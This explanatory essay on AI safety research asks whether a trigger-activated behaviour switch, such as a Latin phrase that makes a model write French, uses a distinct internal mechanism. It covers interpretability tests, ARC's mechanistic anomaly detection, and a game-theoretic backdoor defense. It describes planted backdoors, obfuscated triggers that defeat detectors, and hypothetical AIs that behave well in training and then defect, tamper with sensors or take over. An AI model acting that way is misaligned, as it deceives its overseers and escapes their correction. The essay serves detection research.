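# Whether a triggered behaviour switch in a neural network counts as a distinct internal mechanism

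## What is a triggered behaviour switch, and what could be happening inside the model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text and generates longer passages by repeating this step. Training can make a model change its behaviour when a particular cue appears in the input. Researchers call the cue a *trigger* and the change a *behaviour switch*. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone planted during training and that stays hidden until the trigger appears.

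A harmless case shows this most clearly. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 25,600 passages containing a three-word Latin phrase into the training text of a family of English-French language models. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the phrase as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". Each passage begins in English and switches to French after the phrase. In one passage, reprinted in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), the phrase interrupts an English sentence about software for storing "large volumes", which then finishes "de données à une échelle massivement parallèle" (of data on a massively parallel scale). Each passage appeared once in training, among trillions of words. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French in 98.9% of tests on new documents containing the phrase. Without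 the phrase, it continues English text in English.

The French in that passage completes the English sentence. The subject and grammar carry over and only the language changes, so whatever the trigger phrase does inside the model, much of the usual processing for continuing a sentence presumably still happens.

There are two simple pictures of how the phrase could cause the switch. On the *separate* picture, the phrase triggers computation that the model uses for nothing else. Certain components are inactive on all other text, and when they detect the phrase, they make the model output French words through a pathway of their own. On the *shared* picture, the model already represents the language of its output somewhere, because it needs to do so to continue ordinary French text, and the phrase sets that value to "French". Everything downstream then runs as it would after ordinary French text.

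The output is the same French in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it, but intervening on the model can distinguish them. If the trigger has its own route to French, a researcher could remove that route and leave the model's ordinary French intact. If the trigger works through the same language value as ordinary French, removing that value would make the model lose its ordinary French too.

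### The parts of the model

The Gaperon models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; the Latin phrase is nine tokens long. For each token position, the model holds a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter version. Each of the model's 32 layers computes something from the list and adds the result back into it, so information that an early layer adds about the Latin phrase can remain for later layers to use. At the end, a fixed linear map turns the list at the last position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Switching to French means that French tokens get higher logits than English ones.

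*Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every earlier position and copies a weighted mixture of their information into the current one. Information flows only forwards through the text, so when the phrase ends the input, only its final token's position can draw on all nine tokens, and some heads must combine their information there.

*MLP layers* (short for "multilayer perceptron", a plain feed-forward network) work on each position separately, using the list of numbers there to compute new numbers to add to it. In the French example, an MLP near the end of the model could convert a signal for "Latin phrase present" into higher logits for words like *le* and *une*.

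A *direction* is a fixed vector in the space of these lists, along which the model stores some piece of information. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compute a candidate direction for "French". They take paired French and English sentences, subtract the English list from the French one in each pair, and average the differences. If the shared picture is right, the Latin phrase should move the residual stream roughly along this vector. But the average means little at layers where the differences point in unrelated directions from pair to pair.

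A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and outputs a label. Kulumba and colleagues train one at each layer to separate French text from English, then apply the probes to English text followed by the phrase, to find the layer at which the text begins to register as French. If a probe outputs "French", the information is present at that layer, but later layers may not use it. There may still be a signal when a probe outputs "English", but not in the form the probe learned from ordinary French.

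### Testing what causes the switch

Directions and probes describe correlations. To find out which parts of the model cause the French output, researchers intervene in the computation and measure what changes.

*Activation patching* copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. The first run contains the real phrase and heads towards French. In the second run the researcher has spoiled the phrase, and the model stays in English. The third repeats the spoiled run but with one component's activation copied in from the first. If French comes back, that component carried something the switch depends on. Kulumba and colleagues score the result with the logit difference $LD$, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones:

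$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{spoiled}}}{LD_{\text{trigger}} - LD_{\text{spoiled}}} \times 100\%$$

In their experiments, the difference is typically about +5.5 with the phrase intact and −0.9 with it spoiled, so a patch that raised it from −0.9 to +2.3 would count as 50% recovery.

What a patch can reveal depends on how the researcher spoils the phrase. Kulumba and colleagues mostly overwrite it with random noise. This also removes any sign that there were words in that position, and it sometimes reduces the model's output to repeated characters and scraps of code. They repeat their main measurements using common English words instead of noise. Lasnier and colleagues replace the phrase with fake Latin phrases that have the same number of tokens. The two runs then differ in little except which Latin phrase they contain, so the comparison should exclude components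 that merely respond to Latin.

In *ablation*, the researcher instead starts from a run with the phrase intact and removes or overwrites one component. If the output falls back to English, the switch depended on that component. If the output stays in French, the component may be irrelevant, or the model may have a second route to French that compensates. Ablation tests the two pictures most directly when the researcher repeats it on ordinary French text without the trigger, as Lasnier and colleagues do. If removing a component harms both the triggered French and the ordinary French, the two share that component.

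*Steering* adds a direction to the residual stream on an input with no trigger. Antoun and colleagues gave a model the opening of an English article on remote due diligence and added a single vector at a middle layer, and the model continued with "Cet article explore les avantages et les inconvénients". When they added a different vector at the last layer, the model kept writing in English. Successful steering shows that a vector can produce French, but the Latin phrase may not work through that vector. Using tools whose training text never contained the phrase, Antoun and colleagues still found vectors that steer strongly towards French.

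All of these methods need candidate directions to test, and a *sparse autoencoder* supplies them. It is a separate network, trained to rebuild the residual stream's list of numbers $x$ (or the output of a set of heads or an MLP) as a sum of a few vectors out of a very large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, the $d_j$ are the dictionary's fixed vectors, and the $h_j$ are their strengths on this input, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is called a *feature*. The dictionaries that Antoun and colleagues train on the 8-billion-parameter model have at least 32,768 features, and the hope is that one will be active at the end of the Latin phrase and almost nowhere else.

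Such a feature might represent French in general, or any request to change language, rather than the trigger itself. Antoun and colleagues therefore compare each feature's activity on three kinds of text: English followed by the phrase, ordinary requests to translate something into French, and a large random sample of the models' training mixture with the trigger removed. They then ablate a feature by dropping its term from the sum, or steer with it by adding its vector to an untriggered input. The rebuilt list is never exact, and its errors alone can stop the switch, so they count an ablation only where the model still switches at least half the time on the rebuilt list with nothing removed.

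The protocol used by Antoun and colleagues distinguishes detector features from causal handles. A *detector feature* is active when the trigger is present, whether or not it affects the output. A *causal handle* is a feature whose removal suppresses the switch or whose addition induces it. One feature can be both, but many of the detectors they found had almost no effect on the language of the output.

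### Three stages, each shared or separate

Kulumba and colleagues point out that any switch of this kind requires three steps. The model has to detect the cue (*recognition*), pass the signal up through the layers (*carrying*), and turn it into output (*readout*). The question of whether the mechanism is separate or shared arises at each step, although in both pictures the switch is a single thing.

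| Stage | What has to happen | Shared with ordinary text | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Nine tokens, spread over nine positions, register as the phrase | Heads that assemble word fragments in any text also assemble these | Heads do this for the phrase and are otherwise idle |
| Carrying | The signal lasts from the early layers to the late ones | It lies along the direction that French text uses | It lies along a direction that French text leaves alone |
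| Readout | French tokens get higher logits | The MLP that raises them after French text raises them here | An MLP raises them only in response to the trigger |

Each of the three stages can be either shared with other processing or specific to the switch, which gives eight combinations. In the two simplest, the stages are all shared or all specific. Strictly speaking, neither can be right for the Latin phrase that triggers French. The heads that recognise the phrase may well serve all text, but their joint activity on it has to be distinctive, or the model would switch on other Latin as well. The stages can't all be specific to the switch either, because the same final linear map produces the logits for every token in the vocabulary.

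It is still unclear how much of each stage is shared, and a single stage can be partly shared. For example, some of the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger might also be among the ten that matter most for ordinary French. It is also possible for one stage to be shared and another separate. Kulumba and colleagues report this for the French trigger, where the carrying stage looks separate and the readout looks shared. Whether such a mixture counts as "a different mechanism" depends on how the phrase is defined, and it has more than one formal definition.

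### Why planted triggers serve as test cases

The answer matters because researchers use planted triggers to test *mechanistic anomaly detection* methods, which are meant to flag outputs that a model produced for different reasons than its outputs on a *trusted set*, the inputs on which it is assumed to behave normally. Models that reason deceptively of their own accord are hard to obtain, so researchers use backdoored models instead. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) write in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that these provide "a known anomalous mechanism to detect". The tests count every input with the trigger as anomalous and every other input as normal, which is sound only if a different mechanism runs when the trigger is present. Suppose the Latin phrase only sets a value that French text also sets. A detector that correctly found nothing unusual in how the model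 produced its French would then fail the test, while one that only spotted the Latin would pass. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found something close to this second error in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They worked with models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and by a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. They suspected that detectors were picking up the names and not the faulty reasoning, so they added more names and tested on ones absent from the trusted set. Detection got worse or failed to improve on every dataset but one.

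## What does mechanistic anomaly detection mean by a different mechanism?

The term "mechanistic anomaly detection" comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to make AI systems safe. Its founder, Paul Christiano, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of extracting information that a model holds internally but does not report.) Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. A model may process a strange input in the normal way, or an ordinary-looking one in a way that it never used before.

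His formulation starts from a function $f$, which combines the model with some property of its output and returns a number. For the French trigger, $f$ could be the logit difference between French and English words. On a trusted set $D$, the value $f(x)$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain the variance on $D$, and how much comes from new ones.

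On this definition, a mechanism counts as different only relative to whatever explains $D$, and only with regard to the chosen $f$. For example, the same switch to French could be anomalous if the trusted set is English text, but largely normal if the set includes French articles.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's main example is a diamond in a vault. Several cameras point at it, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In every trusted case, the predicted images show the diamond, and the diamond really is there. These predictions follow a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different angles agree, and the object stays the same over time.

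Christiano wants to explain the pattern in terms of the model's weights and inputs. For a model that simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms, and that the arrangement stays the same from one frame to the next. He sets aside explanations that appeal to training, such as that training made the model match reality, because the finished weights determine the model's behaviour however training arrived at them.

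Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two camera frames. The predicted image stays the same, but the normal explanation, that the diamond's atoms stayed in place, no longer applies. The image is now the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not restore the normal explanation. The atoms usually stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances, whereas the swap was a large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. Christiano suggests we could define "not stealing the diamond" as acting so that the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason.

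### The same parts can run a different mechanism

In Christiano's sense, two behaviours can have different mechanisms even if they use the same components. His example is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. He imagines a video-prediction model whose actual goal is to increase the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately on the trusted set because that keeps it in use, but after deployment it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion. Christiano hopes a detector could tell the two behaviours apart although they "involve the same parts of the model", because different mechanisms explain the variance in each.

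A toy formula shows how this is possible:

$$f = h\,b + (1-h)\,s$$

Here $b$ is the answer that follows from the model's beliefs, $s$ is the answer that best serves its hidden goal, and $h$ is 1 for an honest answer and 0 otherwise. The model applies the same formula to every input. On $D$, $h$ is always 1, so variation in $b$ explains all the variance in $f$. On $x^*$, $h$ is 0, so $f = s$. The explanation from $D$, that $f$ follows $b$ while $h$ stays at 1, gives the right value on $x^*$ only if $s$ happens to equal $b$.

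Daniel Filan (2023) put a similar case to Mark Xu, Christiano's collaborator, in an interview on his podcast AXRP. An AI checks each day whether it is day 50, behaves well if it isn't, and attacks if it is. Training covers only the days up to day 40. The check runs every day, so Filan doubted that day 50 would involve a new mechanism. Xu replied that any explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the step "this check always gives the same result". That step is false on day 50, so he would count the behaviour that day as a different mechanism. He was inclined to flag any quantity that stays constant in training and later takes another value.

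So on ARC's notion, changing a value inside machinery that the model always uses can count as a different mechanism. On the shared picture of the French trigger, the phrase sets a language value that ordinary French text also sets. If every trusted input is English, that value is constant on $D$, and Xu's rule flags the switch even though no new component takes part. If $D$ also contains French articles, the value varies there, and the normal reasons cover how the model carries the signal and reads it out. Only the recognition step is new, because on $D$ the value is "French" when the preceding text is French, whereas here nine tokens of Latin set it. Whether this makes the French output anomalous depends on how far back the explanation of that output has to go.

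Christiano is more definite about backdoors. He recommends them as a test case because they provide "two qualitatively different mechanisms driving model behavior". He does not argue for this claim, which is easier to believe in his set-up than for other triggers. In his set-up, a model learns a clean task and also learns to output large numbers on backdoored inputs. Variance hurts performance on the clean task, so the reasons for the small fluctuations there are unlikely to explain a very large output. The French trigger is less clear-cut because ordinary French text also produces a large difference between French and English logits. Christiano considers backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately wants to draw, such as whether the diamond appears on camera because it is in the room or because someone tampered with the camera. He suggests more natural tests, such as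 distinguishing whether a model has a character in a story scream from fear or from excitement.

### Testing which reasons the trusted set requires

A real model's behaviour will have many reasons, and a few cases in the trusted set may have bad ones. In an appendix to the same post, ARC proposes a test that allows for both. In its simplest form, $N$ separate reasons can produce the behaviour, and they do so with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but by preparing the data carefully, the researchers can be confident that the bad ones account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$. They then call a set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if it explains nearly all of the behaviour:

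$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

The test flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain what the model did on that input. To check this, it searches for the plausibly good set that explains the least.

Suppose that reason A accounts for 60% of an effect, B for 39.5% and C for 0.5%. Whether the test can discard a reason depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$:

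| Reasons kept | Share explained | Plausibly good at ε = 1%? | Plausibly good at ε = 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99.5% | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | 60.5% | No | Yes |
| B and C | 40% | No | No |
| A alone | 60% | No | Yes |

With a tolerance of 1%, every plausibly good set contains A and B, so the test flags only inputs that work through C. At 40%, A alone is enough, so the test also flags inputs that work through B.

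This calculation doesn't measure how different the other two reasons are from A. B becomes anomalous because the tolerance rises above its share, although B itself stays the same. The tolerance therefore has to be large enough to cover all the bad reasons together but smaller than the share of any good one, which may be impossible. If a thousand equally common good reasons produce the behaviour, each accounts for 0.1%, and a tolerance of 1% flags every input. Christiano gives the same example with a billion reasons. He suggests either making $\varepsilon$ small enough or asking the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur in roughly their normal proportions.

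For a real network, the reasons would not be separate items with probabilities attached. Christiano replaces them with an explanation $\pi$ of the behaviour on the trusted set, and he replaces the sets of reasons with *sub-explanations*, which keep some of the mechanisms in $\pi$ and ignore others. A lot then depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. Suppose one could be "everything in $\pi$, except on this particular input". It would still explain the whole trusted set, and it would fail on the new input by construction, so the test would flag everything. Christiano therefore requires that choosing a sub-explanation be like picking terms from a sum, and not like training a classifier that can cherry-pick individual cases. (His post gives the danger the other way round, saying that some plausibly good reason would always explain the new case. But the test takes the minimum, so the harm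 comes from sub-explanations that leave the case out.)

This restriction makes the test depend on what counts as a mechanism, because someone has to specify which parts of the computation are terms that a sub-explanation can drop. The test can drop "the phrase sets the language to French" if that is a separate term from "French text sets the language to French", but not if the two are a single term, "the context sets the language".

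### When a good outcome has an unusual cause

Christiano's test can also flag things that we want the AI to do. The diamond can appear safe on camera because nobody tries to steal it, because someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or because someone steals it and tampers with the cameras. If the trusted set contains no robberies, the diamond appears safe there only for the first reason. A clever defence is then as new as tampering, so the test may flag both.

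Christiano gives some reasons to keep going despite this. An AI could still do superhuman work within the normal mechanisms. For deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. Most importantly, he thinks there may be a way to fix the test with two sensors.

Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. The clever defence and an ordinary quiet night both keep the diamond safe, and its safety leads to a good camera image and a normal reading on the plate. Tampering affects the two sensors by a route that doesn't involve the diamond's safety. Christiano therefore tries to identify the diamond's safety as the earliest point where the causal histories of the two normal readings meet.

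Xu gave Filan a numerical example in which the diamond is present half the time in training, so each of two sensors is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on 25% of the time, but both are on 50% of the time because they both respond to the diamond. An explanation of 99.9% of the variance in training has to include this common cause, but it can leave out the rare event that errors in both sensors coincide. When an AI takes an action that sets off both sensors by manipulating their errors, the explanation can therefore account for each reading separately without including the reason they occur together, and the test flags the action. Xu summarised the aim as having the diamond appear on camera "for the normal reason", but be there "for any reason".

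The same approach could apply to the French trigger, and ARC's definition allows two questions about it. A researcher can ask whether the model chooses French words for the normal reason, regardless of what put it in French mode. In that case, a trigger that works through the ordinary language value counts as normal. If the researcher asks about the whole chain from input to output instead, the same trigger counts as anomalous.

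### Can we always tell two mechanisms apart?

Even if two mechanisms are clearly distinct, there may be no fast way to tell which one ran on a given input. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, also from 2022, Christiano takes his hardest example from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a random $a$ smaller than $n$ and passes $n$ if $a^n$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Nearly all composite numbers fail for some $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

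The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. To see why it passes, take any prime $p$ and any $a$ that $p$ does not divide. Fermat's little theorem states that $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. For the three prime factors of 561, the values of $p-1$ are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them divide 560:

$$560 = 2 \times 280 = 10 \times 56 = 16 \times 35$$

So $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, unless that prime divides $a$. Either way, $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by each prime. Because the three primes are distinct, the same is true for their product, 561.

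A number $n$ passes the Fermat test for every $a$ exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each of its prime factors $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets it because its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The calculation and the output are the same in both cases, but the numbers pass for different reasons.

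In Christiano's analogy, primes correspond to cases where the diamond is really there, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. Someone who used the Fermat test to search for a prime with some extra rare property might find a Carmichael number instead. Similarly, someone who used a predictor to search for plans that keep the diamond on camera might find a plan that involves tampering. In a sense, the predictor would contain no information about whether the diamond was really there or tampering had occurred.

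The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by also checking the square roots of 1 that come up in the calculation. With $a = 2$ and $n = 561$, both $2^{560}$ and $2^{280}$ leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but $2^{140}$ leaves 67. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians had to discover this test, and Christiano sees no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a stronger one. A training process might likewise find a good predictor without finding anything that separates its mechanisms.

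At the time, Christiano knew of no function that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to distinguish them. He took little reassurance from this, because a claim about all circuits would have consequences throughout mathematics, and it is hard to look for counterexamples while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely. He gave a roughly 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

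If no such version holds, mechanistic anomaly detection can't solve the problem alone. Christiano argues that interpretability would face the same obstacle, since no amount of understanding helps if no efficient procedure can recognise tampering. He considers alternatives, including making the sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than the intended task, and showing that a dangerous AI would have to "know" what it was doing in some sense researchers could test.

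### A game that leaves mechanisms undefined

Another approach is to avoid the word "mechanism" and define the problem by behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, do this with a game between an attacker and a defender. All the functions in the game output 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions the attacker may use. The game goes as follows:

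1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different output from $f$ on $x^*$, but differs from it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

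The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that almost always agree and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. To win, the defender draws small samples of the given function's behaviour, learns a new function from each sample,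 and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the input in question. The original and backdoored functions disagree so rarely that most samples miss every disagreement. The vote therefore predicts what the original function would have output, and the defender flags the input if the given function's output differs.

"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that if an algorithm can learn a class of functions efficiently, a defender with limited computing time can protect that class. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, although the paper's example is somewhat artificial. The paper also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance for Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

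In the construction behind this last result, the attacker writes a circuit with an explicit special case for the trigger, which is as separate as a mechanism could be. An obfuscator then rewrites the circuit so that no efficient procedure can find the special case. This looks close to the counterexample that Christiano lacked in 2022, except that the defender fails only because they don't know how the attacker built the circuit. With the secret key used in the construction, detecting the trigger would be easy.

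Christiano and colleagues also found a defence that inspects the computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applied to the given input. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long chain of tests to single them out. Take trees with 1,000 leaves and an $\varepsilon$ of $2^{-40}$. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most $1000 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%. The depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 40. If the original tree's leaf is at a depth of less than 20, the backdoored tree's leaf must be deeper than 20, and the defender can flag the trigger. They call such a defence *mechanistic* because it uses how the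 function computed its answer and never runs the function on other inputs.

This doesn't carry over easily to other kinds of function, as an example by Thomas Read shows. With four inputs, the original function is $f = x_3 x_4$, which is 1 when both inputs are 1. There are two ways to write the backdoored version, with $\vee$ meaning "or":

$$f^* = x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_3x_4 \qquad\text{or}\qquad f^* = ((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4x_3)\,x_3$$

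Both formulas give the same output on every input, and they differ from $f$ only on the trigger 1110. In the first, the term $x_1x_2x_3$ acts as a trigger detector. In versions of the example with $n$ inputs, this term equals 1 on a random input with probability only $1/2^{n-1}$. The second formula has no such term, and for any $n$, each of its gates receives every combination of values with probability at least $1/8$. A defender looking for gates in unusual states would find the backdoor in the first formula but miss it in the second.

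So two formulas can compute the same function even though only one of them has a separate trigger mechanism. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might have to rewrite the formula before looking for anomalies. In the game itself, a trigger input counts as an anomaly because the backdoored function and the original give different outputs on it, whether or not a distinct internal mechanism produced the backdoored output.

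It is also an imperfect analogy for deceptive alignment, where a model's own reasoning would determine when it defects. ARC warns that the learn-and-vote strategy probably relies on the trigger being random, and that learning a new model could reproduce whatever caused the deception.

### Objections and replies

Much of the case against ARC's programme concerns how broadly to describe a mechanism. If the description is too narrow, almost anything new counts as an anomaly, so the detector raises an alarm when a robber arrives with an unfamiliar kind of drill and the AI has to respond in a new way. But under a broad enough description even betrayal can count as normal, because a scheming AI behaves well in training to serve its goal and attacks later for the same reason. Filan raised this problem with Xu, using the example of someone learning a new board game. At a high enough level of description,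 the learner reasons as they always have, but so does an AI that is waiting for its chance to take over.

Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". One of his replies is that a model can handle new cases with an old procedure. If it learned to add in training and then receives larger numbers than before, it is still adding, and the detector should not flag this. He also splits the problem into two cases. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set, it is safe to flag everything new, and after a million clean samples the false alarm rate would be around one in a million. The case where the distribution changes is harder, and there Xu relies on the two-sensor method.

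His answer to the day-50 case also depends on a clean trusted set. It works because the check always gives the same result in training. If the model already misbehaves in small ways during training whenever nobody would notice, the check "Could I get away with this?" gives varying results on $D$, and a later attack fits a pattern already present there. The trusted set would have to be diverse enough to cover ordinary situations and contain no such behaviour, and it is doubtful that anyone could build one.

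The two-sensor method also has problems. It assumes that tampering is fragile, meaning that the sensors will disagree if part of it is removed. But honest work can be fragile in the same way, so the method could flag it. Suppose a robber attacks both the diamond and the cameras, and the AI honestly defends them all. Removing half of its defence would also make the sensors disagree. The method could also miss tampering that the AI delegates. If the AI hires someone to fake all the readings, removing the hiring leaves no faked readings, so the sensors agree.

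One could avoid defining "mechanism" by comparing the model with a slower one we trust and counting an input as anomalous whenever their answers would differ. This defines an anomaly precisely, but it doesn't show how to detect one without running the slow model every time. A fast chess network and an exhaustive search often choose the same move, but the network's activations don't obviously correspond to steps of the search in a way that would reveal when the two are about to differ.

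Any explanation of a model's behaviour also has to take some facts about the world as given, because no analysis of the weights can reveal, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. But an explanation that took "the model is honest" as given would be useless for detecting deception. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer says he would learn facts about the data from samples, but would not trust samples of the model's own behaviour. Training has optimised the model to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, but nothing has optimised the world to do so. Winer adds that ARC has spent very little time working on the problem concretely.

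### Where the definition stands

In 2022 Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". ARC was working on *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless someone points out a connection. He thought that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, might also work.

ARC has since narrowed its aim. In its *Competing with sampling* (2025), the goal is to predict a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. The conjecture behind this, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any architecture, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that architecture. ARC already has an algorithm that beats sampling for random multilayer perceptrons, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve on its methods.

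A network with random weights has no planted trigger, and trained networks remain the harder problem. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding the structure in a network and using it in these estimates. ARC plans to record the structure as training adds it to the weights, partly because the finished weights could be too obfuscated to analyse, as in the 2024 result. Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director, and he writes in *Returning to ARC* that for six months he will mainly work on finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect misalignment.

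Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan. Winer, who speaks only for himself, describes it as "mostly on the back burner", though many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it. He says nobody has turned the idea of a good result produced by the wrong mechanism into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Researchers who want to know whether a particular trigger activates a different mechanism therefore have to choose their own test.

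## Do the different tests of "same mechanism" agree on one simple switch?

Researchers have at least four tests for whether two behaviours share a mechanism. They can count the components the behaviours share, look for activations outside their usual range, measure how much two outputs depend on the same weights, or use ARC's test to check whether the reasons for a model's normal variation explain its new output. All four are easy to calculate by hand on a network with three or four weights, and they give different answers.

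### Two networks with the same behaviour

Let the input $n$ be 1 when the text so far is French and 0 when it is English. Let $t$ be 1 when the trigger phrase is present and 0 when it is absent. The output $f$ is the network's tendency to continue in French, a stand-in for the logit difference. Here are two networks that compute it:

$$\text{A:}\quad f = w(pn + at) \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad f = wpn + vat$$

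In both networks, the weight $p$ multiplies the French context signal $n$, and the weight $a$ multiplies the trigger signal $t$. Network A adds the two results in one hidden unit, $h = pn + at$, and a single weight $w$ connects that unit to the output. Network B keeps $pn$ and $at$ in separate hidden units, each with its own output weight.

All the weights are 1, so both networks compute $f = n + t$, and no experiment on inputs and outputs alone could tell them apart. Network A is a small version of the shared picture, although only its readout is shared, because only $a$ responds to the trigger. Network B is the separate picture.

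In the trusted set, $t$ is always 0 and $n$ is 1 half the time, so it contains French and English text in equal amounts and no triggers. The new input is English text with the trigger, which means $n = 0$ and $t = 1$. Both networks output 1, as they do for ordinary French text. The four tests give these results:

| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Component overlap (Jaccard index of the weights on each path) | 1/3 | 0 |
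| Unusual activations in the hidden layer | None | The trigger's unit is 1, and was always 0 before |
| Shared dependence on weights (cosine between gradients) | 1/2 | 0 |
| ARC's test of explained variance | Flags the input | Flags the input |

### Component overlap

The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of items in both, divided by the number in at least one. In network A, French context reaches the output through $p$ and $w$, and the trigger reaches it through $a$ and $w$. The two paths share one of three weights, so their index is 1/3. In network B, French context goes through $p$ and $w$, and the trigger goes through $a$ and $v$. These paths share no weights, so their index is 0.

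*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses this index to compare a language model's circuits for different tasks. It also runs a stricter test of whether one task's circuit can perform another task on its own, as it should if the model uses the same mechanism for both. The two measures mostly agreed across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 when the index counted components and 0.83 when it counted the links between them.

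The tests give different results on network A. If we keep only the French-context circuit, $p$ and $w$, and give it the trigger, the output is 0 because the trigger can only enter through $a$. Network B also outputs 0. By this stricter test, the two behaviours have different mechanisms in both networks, even though they share a readout in A.

### Unusual activations

Many detectors in use look for activations that would be rare on trusted inputs. This approach assumes, as Johnston and colleagues state, that anomalous examples make a network behave in ways that are statistical outliers. A standard measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*. For a single number, this is its distance from the mean on trusted inputs, divided by the standard deviation on those inputs.

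The shared unit $h$ in network A is 0 on half the trusted inputs and 1 on the other half. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every trusted input lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean. On the new input $h$ is 1, which is the same distance from the mean, so a detector on this unit does not flag it as unusual.

A detector on the trigger signal $at$, before it joins the French signal, gets the opposite result. This signal never varies on the trusted set, so any other value is infinitely many standard deviations away. In practice, researchers smooth the estimated spread, which makes the distance very large but finite. In network B the trigger signal has its own hidden unit, so a detector on the hidden layer finds it. But a detector on the output of either network finds nothing, because an output of 1 is ordinary. The result depends on both the network and where the researcher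 places the detector.

In language models, too, this test works for some triggers and fails for others. Keenan and colleagues fitted Mahalanobis detectors to eight layers of a 2-billion-parameter model and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one. With a fixed tag as the trigger, the detectors scored 0.943 once the model had learned the backdoor well. In another experiment, every prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was a biography that described a software engineer. The detectors scored 0.554 in that experiment, barely above chance (0.5). One possible reason is that the model works out the user's job on every prompt, so the trigger only sets an existing signal to a particular value, much as in network A.

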